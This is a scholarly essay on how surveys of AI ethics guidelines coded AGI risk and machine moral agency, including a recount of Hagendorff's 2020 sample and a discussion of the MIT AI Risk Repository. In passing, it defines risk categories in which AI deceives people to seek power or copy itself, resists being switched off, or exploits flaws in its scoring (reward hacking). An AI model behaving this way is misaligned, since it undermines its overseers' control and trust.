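"Liability and Legal Responsibility", under accountability, is the obvious category for the question of who answers for harm. UNI Global Union's principles are in the corpus, and their ban on attributing responsibility to robots belongs here. A proposal to make robots legally responsible would belong here too, since the label does not record which side an issuer took. The wider accountability theme does lean towards people and organisations, though, because it makes little sense to demand remedies from a machine that owns nothing.

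Human control of technology appears in 25 of the 36 documents (69%). Its principles ask for human review of important decisions and for ways to opt out of automated ones. Asking for these does not commit an issuer to rejecting machine moral agency, just as appeal courts review judges' decisions without implying that judges are not moral agents. An issuer could want human review because machines make mistakes, because people affected by a decision deserve an explanation from a person, or because the law requires it. Some issuers do hold that a machine can never be responsible.

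The heading "Human Values and Human Flourishing", under the promotion of human values, covers the standards that AI should serve. Its wording fits Asilomar principle 10, under which the goals of highly autonomous systems should match human values. Such systems would have to follow human values, but that does not make them answerable for their conduct. The heading fits the Montreal Declaration's reference to "all sentient creatures" less well, since the phrase includes more than humans.

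A coder would have to split IEEE's passage on the rights and subordination of autonomous systems. The part on subordination belongs under human control, but the part on rights, which is the only one about what a machine might be owed, does not fit naturally under any of the eight themes.

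## Hagendorff (2020): the claim that no guideline discussed AGI

The Berkman Klein study had a category that could include a warning about superintelligence, but its results did not show which documents contained one. Hagendorff, an ethicist at the University of Tübingen, went further and wrote that none of the guidelines in a similar set discussed AGI. But his sample included the Asilomar principles, which mention existential risk, and OpenAI's Charter, which is entirely about AGI.

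Hagendorff also published his rule for deciding when a guideline discusses an issue, so others can check the claim against the documents.

### One reader and 22 issues

Hagendorff mainly wanted to know whether guidelines change what developers do, and he concluded that most often they do not. Part of his evidence is a 2018 experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers worked through eleven ethical scenarios. Those who had seen the Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. If AI guidelines have as little effect, a warning about AGI in a company's principles would do little good.

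Hagendorff found his documents by searching six databases and search engines for six phrases, such as "AI ethics", and following the first 25 results. He also went through reference lists and checked AlgorithmWatch's inventory, where he found three more guidelines. He read only English texts and left out anything more than five years old, most documents with a purely national scope and most corporate policies. He made exceptions for the EU, the United States and China, which he calls the three largest AI "superpowers", and for well-known lists from companies such as Google and Microsoft.

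The October 2019 preprint covers 21 documents. The February 2020 article covers 22, adding a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Hagendorff coded the documents himself and mentions no second reader.

In the preprint's table, Hagendorff marked each document against 22 issues. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 documents, the most of any issue. The protection of whistleblowers appeared in two, and the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and poorly paid data labelling, in one. The table has no row for AGI or existential risk. Hagendorff marked only four issues for OpenAI's Charter, the fewest for any document, including safety, the common good and human oversight.

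### The claim and its revision

In the preprint, Hagendorff called the absence of AGI the "most striking" of the omissions he had found. He wrote that the danger of "a malevolent AGI or existential threats" is "not discussed in any ...", although other writers had discussed it thoroughly.

By the time the article appeared, Hagendorff found this less striking. He now distinguished omissions that have no good reason, such as the political abuse of AI, from those that authors can justify. He put AGI and machine consciousness in the second group, "since those technologies are purely speculative". He still referred to "the fact that artificial general intelligence is not discussed in the guidelines", but his conclusion is a little softer and lists AGI among subjects that the guidelines mention rarely or not at all.

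The revision therefore changed Hagendorff's judgement of the omission but kept the factual claim and, in one respect, broadened it. Hagendorff claims in the preprint that no guideline discusses a certain danger, and in the article that the guidelines do not discuss AGI at all. OpenAI's Charter is hard to reconcile with the preprint's claim and contradicts the article's.

On 28 July 2020 the journal published *Publisher Correction to: The Ethics of AI Ethics*, which deals only with the table. The publisher had printed it in low resolution and replaced it with a larger version. The correction did not change the claim about AGI.

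### A recount of the sample

Hagendorff's rule requires at least a paragraph on an issue, except in guidelines so short that they consist entirely of brief mentions.

The IEEE draft of 2016 meets the rule without the exception because its chapter on AGI and superintelligence takes up seven of 138 pages. OpenAI's Charter also meets the rule easily, although it is only 441 words long by Hagendorff's count. The abbreviation "AGI" appears in it twelve times, and the principle on long-term safety consists of two paragraphs on the dangers of developing AGI.

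The Asilomar principles need the exception because each is a single sentence. The whole text has 646 words, and the five principles on longer-term issues make up nearly a fifth of it. Hagendorff evidently accepted single sentences from this document elsewhere. He marked it for the issue "dual-use problem, military, AI arms race", and its only principles about races of any kind are one sentence on autonomous weapons and one on cutting corners on safety. By the same standard, the sentence on "catastrophic or existential risks" should also earn a mark.

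The same comparison applies to the 766-word *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, which Hagendorff marked as covering public awareness and education. The document has one sentence under "Education and Training" and two under "Long-term Planning", the first of which is about the risks of AGI and superintelligence. It would be inconsistent to count the sentence on education but not the one on AGI.

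The other two candidates are less clear. The 2016 US government report discusses superintelligence only to set the concern aside. This discussion should count under Hagendorff's rule, which applies whatever position a document takes. Someone looking for documents that treat the danger as a reason to act would leave it out.

The European expert group's guidelines exist in two versions, and Hagendorff cites the draft of December 2018. The European Commission, in *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018), called this draft a working document and reported over 500 comments on it. The final version had been out for about six months when Hagendorff's preprint appeared, so he could have used it. The draft is stronger evidence against his claim than the final version, because it still has the subsection on longer-term concerns that the group later cut down.

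The table below gives a strict and a lenient count. The strict count includes only documents whose issuer treats the risk as a reason for action, a condition Hagendorff did not impose. The lenient count includes any document with at least a paragraph on the subject, whatever position it takes, even if AGI is only one example among several.

| Document | Length in words, by Hagendorff's count | What it contains | Strict | Lenient |
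|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 646 | Five principles on longer-term issues | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, Charter, 2018 | 441 | AGI throughout, and a principle on its safety | Yes | Yes |
| IEEE, draft, 2016 | 40,915 | A seven-page chapter | Yes | Yes |
| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | 766 | The final principle | Yes | Yes |
| US government report, 2016 | 22,787 | A discussion that sets the concern aside | No | Yes |
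| EU expert group, draft, 2018 | 16,546 | A subsection with AGI as one example | No | Yes |
| AI4People report, 2018 | 8,609 | Self-improving AI in a list of threats | No | No |
| IEEE, first edition, 2019 | 108,092 | A note on the missing chapter | No | No |
| **Total** | | | **4 of 21** | **6 of 21** |

Both totals are minimums, because neither a close reading of the other thirteen documents nor the report that Hagendorff added for the article could lower them.

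AGI would have tied with the certification of AI products in Hagendorff's table if four documents were counted as discussing it, and with diversity among AI researchers if six were. He gave rows to three issues that appeared in only one or two documents, so the rarity of AGI cannot be why it lacks one. Even six out of 21 is far below the 17 for privacy, though, so the recount would have supported a claim that few guidelines discuss AGI.

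Journalists had noticed some of these passages at once. The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported on the Charter in April 2018, and its main news was that OpenAI was "all-in on AGI". *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), from TechNode, a news site about technology in China, compared the Beijing principles with those of the OECD, which are also in Hagendorff's sample. TechNode found the OECD's principles bland and credited the Beijing drafters for acknowledging the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

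### Readings that might rescue the claim

Hagendorff may have used "discuss" in a demanding sense, to mean setting out a problem and weighing the arguments. The Asilomar and Beijing principles do not do that, but the IEEE draft does, over seven pages, and one document is enough to refute a claim about all of them. This reading would also make much of his table wrong. Microsoft's principles, for example, are marked for six issues but are only 75 words long, too short to discuss any of them in that sense.

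The word "malevolent" in the preprint offers another defense of the claim, but only a partial one. None of the passages is about a machine that wants to hurt people. IEEE's committee worried about capable systems that pursue the wrong objective, and OpenAI about developers in too much of a hurry to take precautions. So perhaps no guideline discussed malevolent AGI in the literal sense. But Hagendorff's sentence continues with "or existential threats", which Asilomar principle 21 mentions, and the corresponding passage in the article refers simply to AGI.

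A more generous reading is that Hagendorff was looking for a debate about whether anyone should build AGI at all. He wrote that guidelines could discuss AGI and its dangers in connection with possible bans on certain lines of research, since much of the AI community takes them seriously. If he meant this debate, he was right to find little of it. Under the Asilomar principles, self-improving systems would be strictly controlled but not banned, and OpenAI says in its Charter that it will try to build AGI. That omission would be interesting to report, but it is much narrower than the one he described.

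None of these readings quite works. The claim probably arose from how Hagendorff coded the guidelines, though this is a guess about how he worked. He had clearly read the Asilomar principles, because he excluded a book on AI codes of ethics on the grounds that it "merely repeats" them. But his 22 issues did not include AGI, so any mark for OpenAI's promise of long-term safety had to go under "safety, cybersecurity", along with protection against hackers. If he then looked through the finished table for gaps, he would have found AGI missing, which would explain how he made a false statement about famous documents he knew.

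### Consciousness, legal status and robots

Hagendorff claims in both versions that all the guidelines omit machine consciousness. This claim holds up much better than the one about AGI. The clearest exception is again the European draft, which lists artificial consciousness among its longer-term concerns, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019) noted.

The sample therefore does mention consciousness, but one example in a list may not satisfy the paragraph rule. The IEEE draft mentions the "moral weight" of some AI systems only in isolation, in a very long document. A recount would probably find that zero or one of the guidelines cover consciousness. Hagendorff was wrong to write that all of them omit it, but he was close to right by his own standard.

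The only row in the table that comes near machine agency is "legislative framework, legal status of AI systems". This label combines two different subjects, since a document can call for new laws on AI without discussing whether a machine could have rights and duties of its own. The question in Asilomar principle 2 about what legal status AI should have would fit the row, and so would a plain request for regulation. Hagendorff ordered his rows by frequency, and this one falls between issues with ten mentions and issues with eight. That means eight to ten documents were counted, but there is no way to tell how many of them discussed the legal standing of machines.

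The sample also lacks most of the documents that take a clear position on machine agency, including those by Sage, the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, the European Parliament and UNI Global Union. Hagendorff's criteria would have excluded the principles of robotics by the British research council's experts both because they concern robotics and because they date from 2010.

Of the remaining documents, IEEE's two editions have the most on machine agency, including the later edition's expectation that machines should follow a community's norms. In its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, the European High-Level Expert Group on AI also lists artificial moral agents as a longer-term concern and insists that AI must not undermine "the necessity for human responsibility". That sentence is part of a principle about human autonomy, so it would most naturally count towards one of Hagendorff's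 rows on autonomy or accountability.

Hagendorff also distinguishes guidelines from research on machines that make moral decisions. At the start of his method section, he mentions work on building ethical principles into the decision routines of autonomous machines, and surveys about trolley problems, in which a vehicle must hit one person or another. He then explains that his paper is mainly about comprehensive guidelines. This is a sensible limit for an inventory, because a paper on how to program a moral rule is not a guideline. But it makes his table the wrong place to find out whether people in AI ethics were thinking about artificial moral agents.

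Hagendorff does name robot ethics as a gap, and acknowledges that his choice of documents caused it. His example is devices that resemble people, such as voice assistants. Drawing on Immanuel Kant's argument about cruelty, he suggests that people who abuse such devices may become more likely to be violent towards one another. This reason for treating machines decently does not assume they can suffer, so a guideline could adopt it and still hold that machines are not moral patients.

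### Who wrote and signed the documents

Hagendorff suggested that the guidelines left out AGI because most of their authors have a background in computer science or its application, not in philosophy "or other speculative disciplines". He wrote that the fear of superintelligence is more common among people without technical experience in AI, such as Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates, while "real" experts generally regard strong AI "as rather absurd". He cited law professor Ryan Calo's paper on AI policy for the experts' view.

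This seems to conflict with the article's preceding sentence, where Hagendorff writes that "significant parts of the AI community" consider AGI and its dangers a likely scenario, citing, among others, a survey of expert opinion by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Both statements could be true of different experts, but then technical knowledge does not explain why anyone would leave the subject out.

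The description of the authors is also doubtful. In the preprint's table, Hagendorff labelled only eight of the 21 documents as coming from industry, with eight from science, three from governments, one from a non-profit, and the Beijing principles from a mixture of backers. "Science" here includes the AI4People report, whose lead author, Luciano Floridi, is a philosopher, and three AI Now reports on the social implications of AI. For the government documents, Inside Privacy's *EU working group publishes draft guidance on AI ethics* describes the European group's members as representatives of industry, academia and non-governmental organisations.

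The guidelines that did raise AGI are among those with the closest links to technical work. OpenAI was building AI, and IEEE is an association of engineers. Zeng led the drafting in Beijing, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' institutes for automation and computing endorsed the result. The Future of Life Institute lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 others as signatories of the Asilomar principles. Technical people would probably not have put AGI into these documents if they found the subject absurd.

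Hagendorff's view has some support. People who sign a list of 23 principles need not agree strongly with every one, and some researchers supported the Asilomar warnings with reservations. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk also reports, in *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference*, that its researchers and advisers helped to develop the principles. Musk, one of Hagendorff's examples of a worried outsider, co-founded OpenAI, though he had distanced himself from the company by the time it published the Charter. The signatures show that technical expertise did not keep the subject out of guidelines, although they don't establish what the average AI researcher believed.

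Elsewhere in the article, Hagendorff observes that guidelines most often mention issues for which engineers have found technical fixes or could find them. This explains the low count better. Companies could offer tools that measure bias or protect privacy, but nobody had a tool that would keep a superintelligent system under control. An issuer that preferred problems it could solve therefore had a reason to leave out superintelligence, whatever its staff thought about the danger.

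### Is "purely speculative" a good reason?

"Speculative" was a fair description of AGI in 2020, since it did not exist, but that may not justify leaving it out of a guideline. Hagendorff's table includes the future of employment, which appears in eight documents and also depends on forecasts. A warning about a catastrophe is useful only if it comes beforehand. The IEEE committee's point that safety is hard to retrofit is another reason to raise the subject early.

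"Purely" was too strong even then, because OpenAI had announced in its Charter that it would attempt to build AGI directly. A guideline author could think that a company with this aim should follow some rules without believing that it would succeed.

Hagendorff's ranking of the omissions is easier to defend as a ranking of priorities. People already label training data and moderate content for low wages, and mines already supply lithium and rare earths. Hagendorff found that virtually no guideline dealt with these problems, and a writer with only one page could reasonably put them ahead of AGI. But that reasoning would apply just as well if AGI were certain to arrive in thirty years.

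Later events have supported his suggestion about banning some lines of research more than his dismissal of the technology. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. The institute lists more than 106,000 signatories, compared with fewer than 6,000 for the Asilomar principles.

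As of 2026, experts still disagree about when AGI will arrive, and some doubt that current methods can produce it at all, so any particular date is speculative. But disagreement about the date is a weak reason for a guideline to ignore the risk, especially when some experts expect AGI soon. Hagendorff later published a review of the ethics of generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators.

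## Later inventories that gave these subjects their own codes

Hagendorff's 2020 table had no row for AGI, so it could not show how many guidelines discussed it. Some later researchers created separate categories for AI that pursues its own goals, or for the moral standing of AI. Their counts are more informative, but they come mostly from research papers, laws and lists of risks. A higher figure in a later study may therefore reflect only a different choice of texts, not a change in guideline authors' views.

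### Two larger collections of guidelines

The mix of organisations that issued the documents in an inventory can change its counts, even if the codes stay the same. Schiff and colleagues compared governments, companies and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), using 112 documents from 25 countries that appeared between 2016 and mid-2019. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 5)* (2021), NGOs covered the widest range of ethical topics. Governments gave more space to economic growth and unemployment, and companies gave more to client-facing issues and technical fixes.

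Suppose long-term risk appears in 20% of NGO documents and 5% of all others. A corpus of 100 documents would contain 8 that mention it if 20 of the documents came from NGOs, and 14 if 60 did. The count would nearly double only because the corpus included more NGO documents.

Schiff and colleagues also found that documents from every sector rarely cover the psychological effects of AI. They could report this only because they had looked for the subject, and being able to detect such gaps is the main advantage of giving a subject its own code. They made their scores public, so other researchers can check them.

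Corrêa and colleagues read 200 documents, which came from 37 countries and six continents according to the trade magazine Lab Manager. Transparency appeared in 82.5% of them, security in 78%, justice in 75.5%, privacy in 68.5% and accountability in 67%. Jobin and her colleagues had found transparency in 87% of their 84 documents and justice in 81%, so the most common principles hardly changed in a corpus more than twice as large. Corrêa and colleagues first posted their paper in June 2022 and published it in a journal in October 2023, so they probably did most of their reading before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

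Besides counting principles, they labelled whole documents as short-term, long-term or mixed. The mixed category also covers the environment and the displacement of workers, so a document with one paragraph on extinction and a document with one paragraph on carbon emissions would both count as mixed. The number of documents that discuss long-term risk in the narrow sense is therefore at least the number labelled long-term, and at most that number plus the number labelled mixed. Coding passages instead of whole documents would have separated discussions of extinction from discussions of carbon emissions.

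In a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the team concedes that it missed valuable discussions by leaving out academic papers. Hagendorff turned to those papers for his next review.

### Hagendorff's second review

Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) reviews research on the ethics of systems that produce text, images and other content. He writes that AI ethics began mostly by reacting to technologies already in use, then became "increasingly proactive with the prospect of harms" from misaligned AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. He includes existential risks among the harms that people in the field work to prevent.

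This is a marked change from 2020, when he called AGI "purely speculative". But it is not evidence that guidelines changed, because he was no longer reading them. Even in his first preprint, he wrote that other authors discussed the dangers of AGI thoroughly, so he would have expected to find the subject in research papers then too.

His results did include the subject. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) later split his review into separate risks and compared them with its own list of 24 types. It found 14 of the types in the review, including AI that pursues its own goals but not AI welfare.

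### A code for AI that pursues its own goals

The Repository is a database maintained by researchers at MIT, the University of Queensland and other institutions. The March 2026 version holds 1,725 entries from 74 documents that each propose a classification of AI risks. Most are research papers, and all but five appeared after 2020. Few of the documents would have qualified for the earlier inventories, because they describe what could go wrong with AI rather than offer guidelines for what people should do.

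Slattery and colleagues did not plan a category for misaligned AI from the start. They borrowed a 2022 taxonomy of risks from language models, which had six areas, including misinformation and malicious use. Many entries did not fit. The most common misfits concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, their security, and competition or weak governance. The team revised the list and tried again, over several rounds, until it could place all the relevant risks. The result has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains. The seventh domain, on safety, failures and limitations, contains the two codes that matter most here:

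- Code 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers systems that act against ethical standards or against what people want, especially their designers or users. Such systems may use deception or other dangerous abilities to seek power or spread copies of themselves. The code appears in 49% of the documents.
- Code 7.5, "AI welfare and rights", covers the treatment of AI that might be sentient, including what rights it might have. It appears in 3% of the documents.

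The Berkman Klein team had largely stopped adding principles after about twenty documents. Slattery and colleagues, by contrast, added to the six areas they had borrowed, none of which covered an AI system that resists being switched off.

Code 7.1 covers more than existential risk, so the 49% figure should not be read as the share of documents about that risk. The code's longer description begins with machines that rival or surpass human intelligence and could cause permanent, severe harm. But its short definition also fits a modest system that earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success. Engineers call this reward hacking, and it can be a nuisance without threatening anyone's life.

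The code also doesn't cover some catastrophes. If criminals used a very capable system to build a biological weapon, the AI would be doing what its users wanted, so the entry would belong under malicious use. Code 7.2 covers dangerous capabilities whether the person in charge or the machine misuses them. The team's table marks 35 documents for code 7.1 and 19 for code 7.2, but many have both, so only 37 of the 72 documents with usable entries have either.

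One reviewer coded each entry and discussed it with the team when necessary. Entries that fit several subdomains went into the most relevant one. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that double coding would have reduced the risk of error, and that they haven't tested whether outsiders would sort the entries the same way. Subdomains 7.1 and 7.2 seem especially hard to separate, because a machine that deceives people to gain resources fits both.

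### How the choice of documents affects the percentages

The difference between the Repository's 49% and Hagendorff's 2019 preprint, where four to six of the 21 documents discuss AGI, does not show that concern had doubled, because the two drew on different kinds of documents. Slattery and colleagues searched for texts that classify risks, and "artificial general intelligence" was one of their search terms. A writer listing everything that could go wrong with AI has more reason to mention loss of control than a company drafting promises to its customers.

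The Repository's own history shows a milder version of the same effect. Its first version covered 43 documents, and the team has since added 31 more, all recommended by authors, other experts or website users. Code 7.1 appears in 19 of the first 43 and 16 of the later 31. Excluding two of the first 43 that had no usable entries, the code's share rose from 46% of the original documents to 49% of the full set, which is too small a change to mean much.

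The share for competition between developers changed more. This code includes the worry that companies or states racing to build AI will release unsafe systems. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* gives its share in the first version as 12%, and it is now 21%. More people may have worried about a race, or the experts who recommended documents may have been more interested in it.

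A few of the 74 documents come from governments and are closer to guidelines than the research papers. Code 7.1 appears in a 2023 document from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and a 2024 document from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, but not in a 2024 document from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Three documents cannot establish a trend, but the first two show that official bodies had begun to list the subject among the risks of AI. In 2016 the US government had discussed superintelligence mainly to explain why it should have little influence on policy.

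Stance is also easier to infer here than in an inventory of guidelines. An author who lists something as a risk usually considers it one, whereas a guideline can mention robot personhood to oppose it.

The low figure for AI welfare needs similar care. Its share grew by half from 2% in the first version, but that reflects an increase from one document to two. The first, by Meek and others, dates from 2016. The second is from 2025, and its lead author, Risto Uuk, also worked on the Repository.

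The selection rules may also have lowered the 3% figure. Slattery and colleagues wanted broad classifications, so they excluded documents about a single category of risk. That rule would exclude any paper devoted to AI welfare, including *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 paper by Long and others that they cite. They did not apply the rule very strictly, since one of the 74 documents is coded only for risks from groups of interacting AI systems. Still, the 3% measures how often general lists of AI risks include AI welfare, and it is a poor guide to how much has been written about the subject.

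Within those limits, the separate code let Slattery and colleagues see that almost nobody had included AI welfare. They argue that it deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in more advanced systems. The table by Jobin and her colleagues had no row that could have prompted such an argument about machines.

### Welfare is not agency

Code 7.5 concerns what people might owe to machines. The Repository has no code for the claim that machines should be held responsible for their own acts. Remarks on moral agency are spread over several subdomains, most of which are far larger and mainly about other subjects.

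| Question about a machine | Where the Repository puts it | Share of documents | What else the code covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reason about moral issues? | 7.3, lack of capability or robustness | 56% | Bugs, design errors, failure in unfamiliar conditions |
| Who is legally responsible when it causes harm? | 6.5, governance failure | 27% | Slow regulation, regulators who know less than companies |
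| Can anyone answer for a decision that nobody can explain? | 7.4, lack of transparency or interpretability | 30% | Trade secrets, users' distrust, failed audits |
| Can it be wronged, and should it have rights? | 7.5, AI welfare and rights | 3% | Uncertainty about whether AI is sentient |

The example for moral reasoning is a healthcare system that prioritises patients for treatment but cannot take proper account of justice. Slattery and colleagues treat this as a lack of skill, like a failure to recognise an unusual image. That makes sense in a list of risks, since patients suffer either way, but it means readers cannot tell from the 56% how many authors wanted machines to make moral decisions or thought they could.

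The team notes under governance failure that there is no comprehensive framework for assigning legal responsibility to AI agents. Someone who wants such a framework could agree with that remark, as could someone who thinks only people should ever be liable, and the remark would count under the same code in either case.

The Repository's second classification, which sorts entries by cause, could easily mislead a reader interested in agency. It attributes 42% of the entries to AI systems, 38% to humans and 20% to both or neither. It also records whether the harm was intentional, which the team defines as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.

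An entry counts as caused by AI if the harm comes from something the system does, including producing offensive text that nobody wanted. The 42% therefore does not mean that these frameworks describe AI as a moral agent. Even with the team's minimal definition of intent, harms that AI causes intentionally after its release make up only 5% of the entries, against 14% for unintentional ones. Slattery and colleagues add that the division between human and AI causes is a simplification, because many risks arise from the way people and AI systems interact.

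### Laws and bills

In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025) applied the same 24 codes to more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of laws, standards and similar texts on AI at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The collection had grown to over 1,000 documents by March 2026, the date of the latest snapshot in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. Most of the documents come from the United States, and many are proposals that never became law.

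The researchers used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to do the coding. They chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's short account of the project, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. Six documents are enough to reveal that a model misreads common subjects such as privacy, but they are a weak test for rare ones. If 3% of legal documents dealt with AI welfare, as in the Repository, the chance that a random six would include none is about five in six. The test might then show that the model doesn't report AI welfare where it is absent, but not that it would detect it where it is present.

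AI welfare and rights nevertheless came last again in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's ranking of subdomains by how many documents cover them. Risks from interacting AI systems were second to last, while the five most covered subdomains included security, privacy and transparency. The same two subdomains are the rarest in the Repository, where people coded mostly academic texts. This agreement makes it more credible that writers on AI risk and lawmakers both neglect AI welfare, although the two projects share definitions and some researchers.

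AI that pursues its own goals is on neither list, so among laws and similar documents it ranks somewhere between sixth and nineteenth of the 24. In the Repository it ranks sixth. Lawmakers may be less interested in it than people who write risk frameworks are, but the range is too wide to tell.

An older page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, suggests that AI welfare ranks low because legislators prefer model safety to "human centered risks such as AI Welfare and Rights". "Human centered" is an odd description of the only subdomain in which the possible victim is a machine. The current page instead calls AI welfare an emerging consideration and suggests that coverage may depend on how mature a topic is and whether lawmakers have legal or technical tools for it.

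Both versions of the map are weakest on governance failure, the subdomain that includes legal responsibility for harm. The older page carries a warning that the model did not interpret "governance failure" well enough for anyone to rely on its count. The current page has a more general warning that the model tends to record coverage wherever a text contains the language of governance, which almost every law does. A bill stating that an AI system can never be a legal person, and that its owner must pay for any damage, might be counted under governance failure, AI welfare and rights, or both. None of these results would show that the bill was against machine responsibility.

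A scale for the strength of a provision solves only part of this problem. In *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) scored 21 governance instruments on 29 types of risk. An instrument scored 0 for leaving a risk out, 1 for mentioning it, 2 for including some measures against it, and 3 for including measures with enforcement. The average was 0.64, below the score for a mention. On such a scale, a footnote about superintelligence and a binding limit on its development would no longer count the same. But the scale works only if everyone agrees on what the danger is. One lawmaker may want to prevent legal personhood for robots and another may want to introduce it, and both could write strong, enforceable rules.

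## The same passages compared across the coding schemes

Comparing how the inventories of 2018 to 2020 coded the same few passages is more informative than turning to the later inventories. Those mostly covered other kinds of text, so they cannot show how the guidelines written between 2016 and 2019 would have been coded under a different scheme.

### Six passages in five inventories

Four of the passages below concern long-term risk: Asilomar principle 21 on existential risk, the OpenAI Charter's statements about AGI, IEEE's chapter on AGI and superintelligence, and Beijing's "Long-term Planning" principle. The other two concern machine agency. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence wanted AI to follow the society's own guidelines, and UNI Global Union wanted to ban attributing responsibility to robots.

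In the table, "own code" means the team had a category for the subject and counted the passage towards it. "Merged" means the passage counted only towards a broader category, and "lost" means its main point is missing from the published results. No team published how it coded every passage, so entries marked "inferred" are based on a team's rules or examples.

| Passage | Zeng and colleagues, 2018 | Floridi and Cowls, 2019 | Jobin and colleagues, 2019 | Fjeld and colleagues, 2020 | Hagendorff, 2020 |
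|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principle 21 on existential risk | In corpus. Lost, as it contains no AGI keyword (inferred) | In corpus. Merged into non-maleficence (inferred) | In corpus. Merged into long-term effects or safety (inferred) | In corpus. Merged into safety (inferred), and denied in the prose |
| OpenAI's Charter on AGI | In corpus. Own code (inferred) | Not in corpus | In corpus. Lost, though the Charter is cited for other points | Not in corpus | In corpus. Merged into safety (inferred), and denied in the prose |
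| IEEE's AGI chapter | Version 2 in corpus, but only its general principles | Version 2 in corpus, but only its general principles | Version 2 in corpus. Lost | Only the 2019 edition, which lacks the chapter | 2016 draft in corpus. Merged into safety (inferred), and denied in the prose |
| Beijing's planning principle | Not in corpus | Not in corpus | Not in corpus | In corpus. Merged into long-term effects, or partly excluded as a call for research (inferred) | In corpus. Merged into safety (inferred), and denied in the prose |
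| The Japanese society's rule for AI | In corpus. Prose only | Not in corpus | In corpus. Lost, except for a note in the supplement | Not in corpus | Not in corpus |
| UNI's ban on responsible robots | In corpus. Merged into accountability (inferred) | Not in corpus | In corpus. Merged into responsibility, with its position in the prose | In corpus. Merged into liability (inferred) | Not in corpus |

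The second version of IEEE's guidelines, from December 2017, still had a chapter on AGI and superintelligence. Jobin and colleagues' supplement says they considered the whole of that version, but only the general principles of the 2019 edition. Their coder should therefore have read the chapter, but nothing in their results recognisably reflects it.

The table has 30 cells. In 11 of them, the team did not have the document or had only an edition without the passage. In two more, the team had the document but did not code the relevant chapter. In the other 17, a coder had the passage to read, but it clearly got its own code in only one, OpenAI's Charter in Zeng's inventory. The Asilomar sentence on existential risk was in all five corpora, but no team gave it its own code. These proportions describe only six prominent passages, not guidelines in general.

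### What caused the losses

Most exclusions from a corpus had ordinary reasons. The Beijing principles came out too late for three of the teams, and Floridi and Cowls compared only six documents. The Japanese rule was also missing from three teams' corpora. A larger corpus would have helped with that omission, but not with the coding of Asilomar.

The choice of which pages to code explains only two cells, but it mattered more widely. Researchers who code only excerpts can miss a subject that a document covers, and readers who see the document listed in the corpus will not suspect the omission. This fault is also the easiest to repair, because the team already has the missing pages.

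Merging affected more of the passages that coders did read. How much it mattered depended on what a team's categories were for. Jobin and colleagues published a table of ethical principles, such as privacy and solidarity. Extinction is an event, and "robots cannot be responsible" is a claim about whom to blame, so neither fits easily into a list of values. Zeng and colleagues listed topics, so AGI fits easily into their scheme. The supplement by Jobin and colleagues has a separate list of risks, where long-term risk would have fitted well, but it has no theme of its own there either.

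It is harder to say how much damage came from fixing the codes early. Floridi and Cowls started from the principles of medical ethics, and the Berkman Klein team had largely settled its list before the Beijing principles came out, so both had to fit new subjects under existing headings. But Jobin and colleagues labelled their texts without a fixed list and still ended up with no category for long-term risk or machine moral agency. Keeping the list open longer would therefore not have been enough unless the team was also willing to report something other than a value.

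Hagendorff's four cells are different because he made a false statement as well as merging categories. He marked all four documents for "safety, cybersecurity" and then denied that any guideline discussed the danger of AGI. His method section cites a paper that could have alerted him to the error. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* reports that most of its documents did not cover AGI, which implies that some did, and two of the documents in that corpus, Asilomar and OpenAI's Charter, were also in his.

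### Were the subjects too rare to code?

The teams kept some categories that very few guidelines mentioned. Jobin and colleagues kept solidarity, the Berkman Klein team kept the right to erasure (a person's right to have their data deleted), and Hagendorff kept the hidden costs of AI. These examples weaken one defence of the inventories, which is that hardly any guideline discussed long-term risk or machine moral agency and a team cannot give every remark its own category.

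| Inventory | Rare category that the team kept | Documents on long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues, 84 documents | Solidarity: 6 (7%) | At least 3 (4%), or 7 (8%) with brief or sceptical mentions |
| Fjeld and colleagues, 36 documents | Right to erasure: 2 (6%) | At least 2 (6%) |
| Hagendorff, 21 documents in the preprint | Hidden costs: 1 (5%) | 4 to 6 (19–29%) |

Rarity does not explain how Hagendorff's table treats long-term risk, which comes up much more often than hidden costs in the recount. In the Berkman Klein corpus, at least two documents, the Asilomar and Beijing principles, address long-term risk, and only two address erasure. China's national principles would be a third document on long-term risk if the phrase "increasingly advanced AI" counts as a reference to it.

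The defence works better for the 84 documents. Three of them treat long-term risk as a reason to act: the Asilomar principles, OpenAI's Charter and the second version of IEEE's guidelines. Four others at least mention AI that might surpass people or improve itself: the US government report, the European expert group's guidelines, the AI4People report and the European Parliament's report on robotics.

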